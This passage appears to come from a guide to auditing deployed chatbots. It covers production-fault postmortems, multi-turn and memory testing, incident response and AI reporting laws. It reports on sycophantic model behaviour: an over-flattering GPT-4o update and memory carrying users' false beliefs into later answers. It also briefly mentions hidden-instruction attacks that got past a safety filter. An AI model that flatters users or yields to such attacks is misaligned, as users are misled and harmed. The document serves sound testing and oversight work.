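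In August and early September 2025, three faults in the software and servers that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic shared out traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
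- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a hidden compiler bug that sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word. The bug came and went with unrelated conditions, such as how many requests the server handled together.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

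The first fault was hard to detect from an average when it affected few requests. Suppose Claude normally fails 5% of an operator's probes, but fails 20% of those that are misrouted. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate is 5.12%, and the operator would need about 260,000 probes for a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise. With 16% misrouted, the rate is 7.4%, and about 730 probes would give the same chance. In either case, testing each group of servers separately would probably reveal the problem after a few dozen probes on the faulty group.

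The routing was also "sticky", meaning that later messages from the same user tended to go to the same server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. A tester with a single account might have seen no failures or far more than was typical, so testers should send probes from many accounts and record which server handled each probe.

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. An operator can run a simple automatic check like this on every reply and catch rare faults that a sample would miss. The new measures did not prevent the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, which internal evaluations again failed to reproduce at first.

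### How to test changes over a long conversation

An update can change how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation without changing its average score. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in which another model played a user drawn into conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudo-science. On the ChatGPT website, the two models referred the user to outside help about equally often overall. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. A user who has become more deluded by then is likely to need them most.

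Results also depended on the route used to reach the model. GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often on the website as through the programming interface, although OpenAI describes the two as closely matched. Through the programming interface, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August 2025, but by October the balance had reversed. As Kaplan notes, the provider can point that model name at updated versions, so this is not evidence of a secret change to a fixed version. Each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations, and the human graders agreed only moderately, so the study is better evidence for these large differences than for small ones.

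Testers can use two kinds of multi-turn script. With a word-for-word script, they send the same 20 messages every time, which makes results easy to compare, although later messages may not fit the chatbot's replies. A looser script sets goals for a simulated user, such as mentioning a sleepless week by turn five and rejecting the first offer of help, and a model writes the messages. The conversation is more natural, but testers should keep the simulating model's version fixed, because a change in that model can look like a change in the chatbot.

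To isolate the effect of length, a tester can put the same critical message at turn 1, turn 10 or turn 30 of otherwise harmless conversations. If the chatbot fails 2% of the time at turn 1 and 12% at turn 30, length is the likely cause. A second group of conversations, in which the user gradually pushes towards a harmful topic, shows how much that pressure adds to the failure rate. Testers should report results by turn but count each conversation as one independent test, however many turns it has.

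### How to test changes caused by memory

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that memory can carry a user's belief into a later conversation without the user repeating it. Suppose someone tells a chatbot in March that vaccines are dangerous and asks in June about the side effects of a flu jab. The stored belief may make the second answer more alarming than the facts justify, which *PersistBench* (2026) calls memory-induced sycophancy. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that once an AI agent had rewritten a user's claim as guidance for itself, it also applied the claim to unrelated subjects.

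*OP-Bench* (2026) compared replies to the same questions with and without memory. With memory on, the replies used more agreeable and deferential language, whatever the user's background. For those replies, the model also had instructions to act as the user's friend and make its answers personal, so memory alone may not explain the whole difference.

To test a live product, an auditor needs aged accounts, which testers have used for weeks according to a script. An aged account that starts to fail does not by itself show whether its history or an update is to blame. Comparing three groups of accounts can separate these causes, as in this invented example:

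| Accounts | Failures in January | Failures in April |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 4% | 4% |
| One month of scripted history, built anew each time | 5% | 5% |
| The same accounts throughout, with a growing history | 5% | 12% |

The growing history is probably the cause here. If failures had also risen in the accounts with one month of history, an update to the memory feature would be a better explanation. If they had risen in all three groups, the whole system would probably have changed.

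Probes can enter an account's memory and affect later answers. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by using temporary chats, but they therefore could not test the effects of memory. An auditor can instead prepare more accounts than needed and send the critical probe to each account only once, at the end of its script. The number of accounts matters more than the number of probes, because 300 probes sent from three accounts test the effects of only three histories. If the product lets users view its stored notes, testers should save a copy before each probe so that they can match a bad answer to the note that may have caused it.

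## Responding to findings and reporting incidents

When an alarm sounds or a tester reports a dangerous reply, the operator has to decide whether the problem is real, how serious it is and what to do while engineers look for the cause. The operator should choose in advance who makes each decision, because the people on duty may be tired and a colleague's launch may depend on what they decide.

### From signal to closure

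| Step | Who decides | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Head of monitoring | The failure recurs in new probes or regraded records, or the records explain the false alarm |
| Judge severity | Safety lead, with a relevant specialist such as a clinician | A written severity level and an estimated range for the number of people affected |
| Contain | An incident lead who can switch off features without the product team's consent | Live probes show that the harm has stopped in the app and the programming interface |
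| Notify | Legal lead | Dated receipts from authorities and copies of messages to users |
| Repair | Engineering lead | The failure disappears with the repair and returns without it |
| Retest | Someone who did not work on the repair | New cases meet the threshold, and the other two properties are no worse |
| Publish | A senior executive who answers to the board | A public account with dates, cause, scale and remaining faults |

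The steps overlap in practice. Some legal deadlines are as short as 24 hours, so operators can't wait for a repair before notifying, and they may have to begin containment before they are sure of the facts. Suppose children express suicidal thoughts to a chatbot in 10,000 conversations a month, and the share without a proper crisis referral has doubled from 5% to 10%. Each day the operator spends confirming the rise, about 17 more children than before go without a proper referral. The operator could immediately add a fixed message with a crisis number to these conversations, which would do little harm if the alarm proved false.

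Before changing anything, staff should save the faulty version, its settings and the relevant logs, or they may never be able to reproduce the failure. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text of the AI Act's rule on serious incidents, requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives changes to log files and disabled monitoring tools as examples to consider.

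### Trigger levels agreed in advance

The table shows possible levels for the crisis-referral requirement, which allows at most 5% of conversations to fail.

| Level | Trigger | Action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closer sampling | A monitoring alarm or one credible complaint | Grade 500 different recent conversations | 2 days |
| 2. Restriction | 35 or more failures in the 500 | Stop other updates; show the fixed crisis message | 12 hours |
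| 3. Rollback | 64 or more failures, or one confirmed reply that encourages self-harm | Return to the last version that passed | 4 hours |
| 4. Withdrawal | Severe failures continue after the rollback, or no safe version exists | Close the chatbot to under-18s | 1 hour |

The counts come from the 95% Wilson interval. With 35 failures in 500, the whole interval lies above 5%, and with 64 it lies above 10%. A result of 26 to 34 failures is over the 5% limit but could be due to chance, so the plan should also specify the size of a second sample. These numbers are only an example.

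Strict triggers can force a bad decision. For instance, if the previous version has a security flaw that the new one fixed, a rollback to protect children would expose everyone's data. The incident lead should be able to depart from the table, but only with a written reason that an auditor can read later.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

When OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it had no such rule for problems with the model's behaviour. Some expert testers were uneasy about the model, but they had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to good test scores and user reactions. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

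A test for sycophancy might not have changed the decision. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block releases. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI might have set aside a poor score on a new sycophancy test, as it did the testers' doubts, because nobody would have been required to act on it.

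Late on the Sunday when the problem became clear, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Withdrawal therefore took roughly two days after the problem became clear, and four after the rollout ended on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Operators that rehearse a rollback will at least know how long one takes.

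After the April update, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some users. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations.

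These are sensible changes, but OpenAI did not specify how strong a tester's concern has to be or who may overrule it. Letting any uneasy tester block a launch would delay many good updates, so the operator could agree to delay a launch by three days if two testers independently report the same concern, while someone writes a test for it. In this case, sending a few dozen prompts from users with rash plans to both the old and new versions might well have revealed the difference.

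### Testing the repair

Retesting only the prompts that failed makes a repair look better than it is. Suppose investigators collect 40 prompts that got a bad reply from the chatbot, and it fails on each of them about half the time. On a retest, about 20 will pass even if nobody has repaired anything, because the investigators chose prompts that had just failed. They should therefore run both the old and repaired versions several times on each prompt.

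Even if all 40 prompts now pass every time, the engineers may have fixed the chatbot only for those wordings. To show that the repaired chatbot meets the threshold, the tester needs enough conversations that the engineers have never seen.

A repair can also damage the other two properties. Suppose a chatbot has given teenagers dangerous dieting advice, and engineers add a filter that sends every message about food or weight to a smaller, more cautious model. The tester runs 1,000 new cases of each kind:

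| Property | Result per 1,000 cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Harmful replies to risky dieting questions | 40 | 6 |
| Accuracy | Correct answers to ordinary health questions | 930 | 810 |
| Accuracy | Refusals of ordinary health questions | 20 | 150 |
| Cyber-resilience | Successful attacks by hidden instructions | 10 | 25 |

The filter prevents most harmful replies, but a teenager with diabetes may no longer learn what to eat before football. An operator that looked only at errors as a share of answers would see a slight improvement, from 5.1% to 4.7%, because the chatbot now refuses so many questions. Attacks succeed more often because the smaller model is easier to trick. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the strongest coding attacker succeeded only through the older model to which a filter had redirected requests.

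The strict filter might still be justified for a few days to contain the problem. For a lasting repair, the engineers would have to narrow it, perhaps to requests for extreme diets, and repeat all four tests. They should test the repair together with the other changes due for release, since each change in OpenAI's April update had looked beneficial on its own.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

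An operator may also have to report an incident to a public authority. Two EU laws and two American state laws set different triggers and deadlines.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | Article 73 requires no publication | Formally, since 2 August 2026, but with little to apply to |
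| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers exploit a product's vulnerability, or a severe incident affects its security | Warning in 24 hours; full notification in 72; final report later | National cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reports go to authorities | Reporting duties: yes, since 11 September 2026 |
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Yes, since January 2026 |
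| New York RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports on AI safety risks | No, from 1 January 2027 |

The status of Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is confusing. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers agreed to delay. But the European Union's amending regulation left Article 73, like the monitoring duty in Article 72, formally in force with little to apply to until the postponed high-risk rules take effect. The Commission had not published its final guidance by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

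Developers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate EU duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The National Law Review notes that the amendment did not delay this duty. When high-risk reporting begins, the AI Office will also receive most reports about systems whose provider built the underlying model.

The reporting rules on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page apply to makers of "products with digital elements", which NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes as hardware and software products. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the rules also cover products already on the market. A chatbot available only as a website may fall outside the Act, so its operator needs legal advice. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix is available, so a slow repair also delays the report. A flaw does not trigger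 the duty if no attacker has used it, which Microsoft said was the case with EchoLeak.

California sets a very high threshold for reporting incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists triggers such as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up its network), and harm from a catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through a state portal (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025).

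New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Incident reports will have to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* states that New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. Illinois will also allow 72 hours, but according to Cooley, a law firm, they will start when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. If staff receive strong evidence on 1 March but confirm the incident only on 9 March, the deadline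 is 12 March under New York's rule and 4 March under Illinois's. The operator's log should therefore record when staff first learned each fact.

### What the reporting laws leave out

Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a fourteen-year-old to stop eating, and she ends up in hospital. None of the four laws in the table clearly requires a report. The chatbot is not a high-risk system merely because children use it, no attacker was involved, and one injury falls far short of a catastrophe. If the chatbot runs on one of the largest general-purpose models, the model's developer might have to tell the AI Office, but only if it learns of the case.

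Small errors are even less likely to reach an authority. Suppose a tax chatbot gives 1 million answers a month, 2% of them are wrong, and each wrong answer costs the user £25 on average. In total, 20,000 people lose £500,000 a month, but no single loss is serious and most of the people affected never discover the cause. The European Commission's draft guidance counts a significant drop in accuracy as an incident or malfunction, but the provider has to report it only if it leads to one of the serious harms in the Act. The chatbot's accuracy may not even have dropped, because it could have been wrong 2% of the time since its release.

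An operator can close part of this gap by setting its own thresholds for accumulated harm. It might open an incident when estimated losses from one type of error pass £50,000 in a month, or when 30 users report the same mistake. Regulators would learn more about such errors from regular figures than from incident reports. Once its law takes effect, Illinois will require large developers to send summaries of certain catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. A similar duty for error rates would need a common definition of an error, or each operator would choose the definition that made its own rate look lowest.

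### Incident databases

Public databases record some cases that no law covers. A non-profit group runs the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public, many of them news articles. Its editors sort these reports into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an AI Incidents Monitor that searches news coverage automatically.

Incident databases compiled from news reports depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. Suppose that in one year chatbots contribute to ten deaths and give a million people wrong tax answers. If the press reports half of the deaths and one in 100,000 of the tax errors, a database will contain five deaths and ten tax errors. Deaths will make up a third of the entries but about one in 100,000 of the harms. Famous companies also attract more coverage than obscure ones, and the number of entries can rise simply because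 editors have become more interested in AI.

The databases are still a good source of ideas for probes. The operator of a homework chatbot could read every entry that involves a child and check whether its own product would fail the same way. The operator shouldn't use the number of entries to compare products or claim that AI is becoming more or less safe.

Better data would have to come from operators, and Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents. California's yearly summaries will add little. They will cover only critical safety incidents, and because they will be anonymous, other operators may not learn which product or version to check.

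### Confidential or public findings

Companies have reasons to keep audit findings confidential. A report may describe an attack that still works or quote a child's conversation. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies facing such audits, warns that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. The risk of disclosure in court also matters to the public, because it may lead staff to tell auditors less and auditors to write more vaguely.

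People who rely on a product have an interest in knowing its faults, and publishing findings lets other operators check for the same ones. Publication also makes it harder for a company to ignore a finding or quote only the favourable parts. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can be candid without damaging its standing. Willison (2025), a software developer, called its first explanation of the sycophancy update "relatively thin" but welcomed the detailed second one, which he likened to a good report on a service outage. However, OpenAI published that account voluntarily, and a company can keep quiet about its more embarrassing failures.

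Adam's Law keeps full reports confidential even when the attorney general obtains one, while Illinois will require developers to publish a summary and a redacted version of a report within 30 days of receiving it.

The Illinois approach is better, provided the redactions are narrow. Readers need the version tested, the dates, the pass rule, the number of failures and the limits on the auditor's access to judge the conclusion, and these details seldom help an attacker. Working attack prompts can stay secret until the operator has fixed the flaw and an independent tester has confirmed the fix. The audit contract could set a deadline, such as 90 days after the finding, for the operator to publish the details or explain publicly why it is still withholding them. Children's conversations should stay private permanently, but the auditor can publish invented examples that show the same failure.
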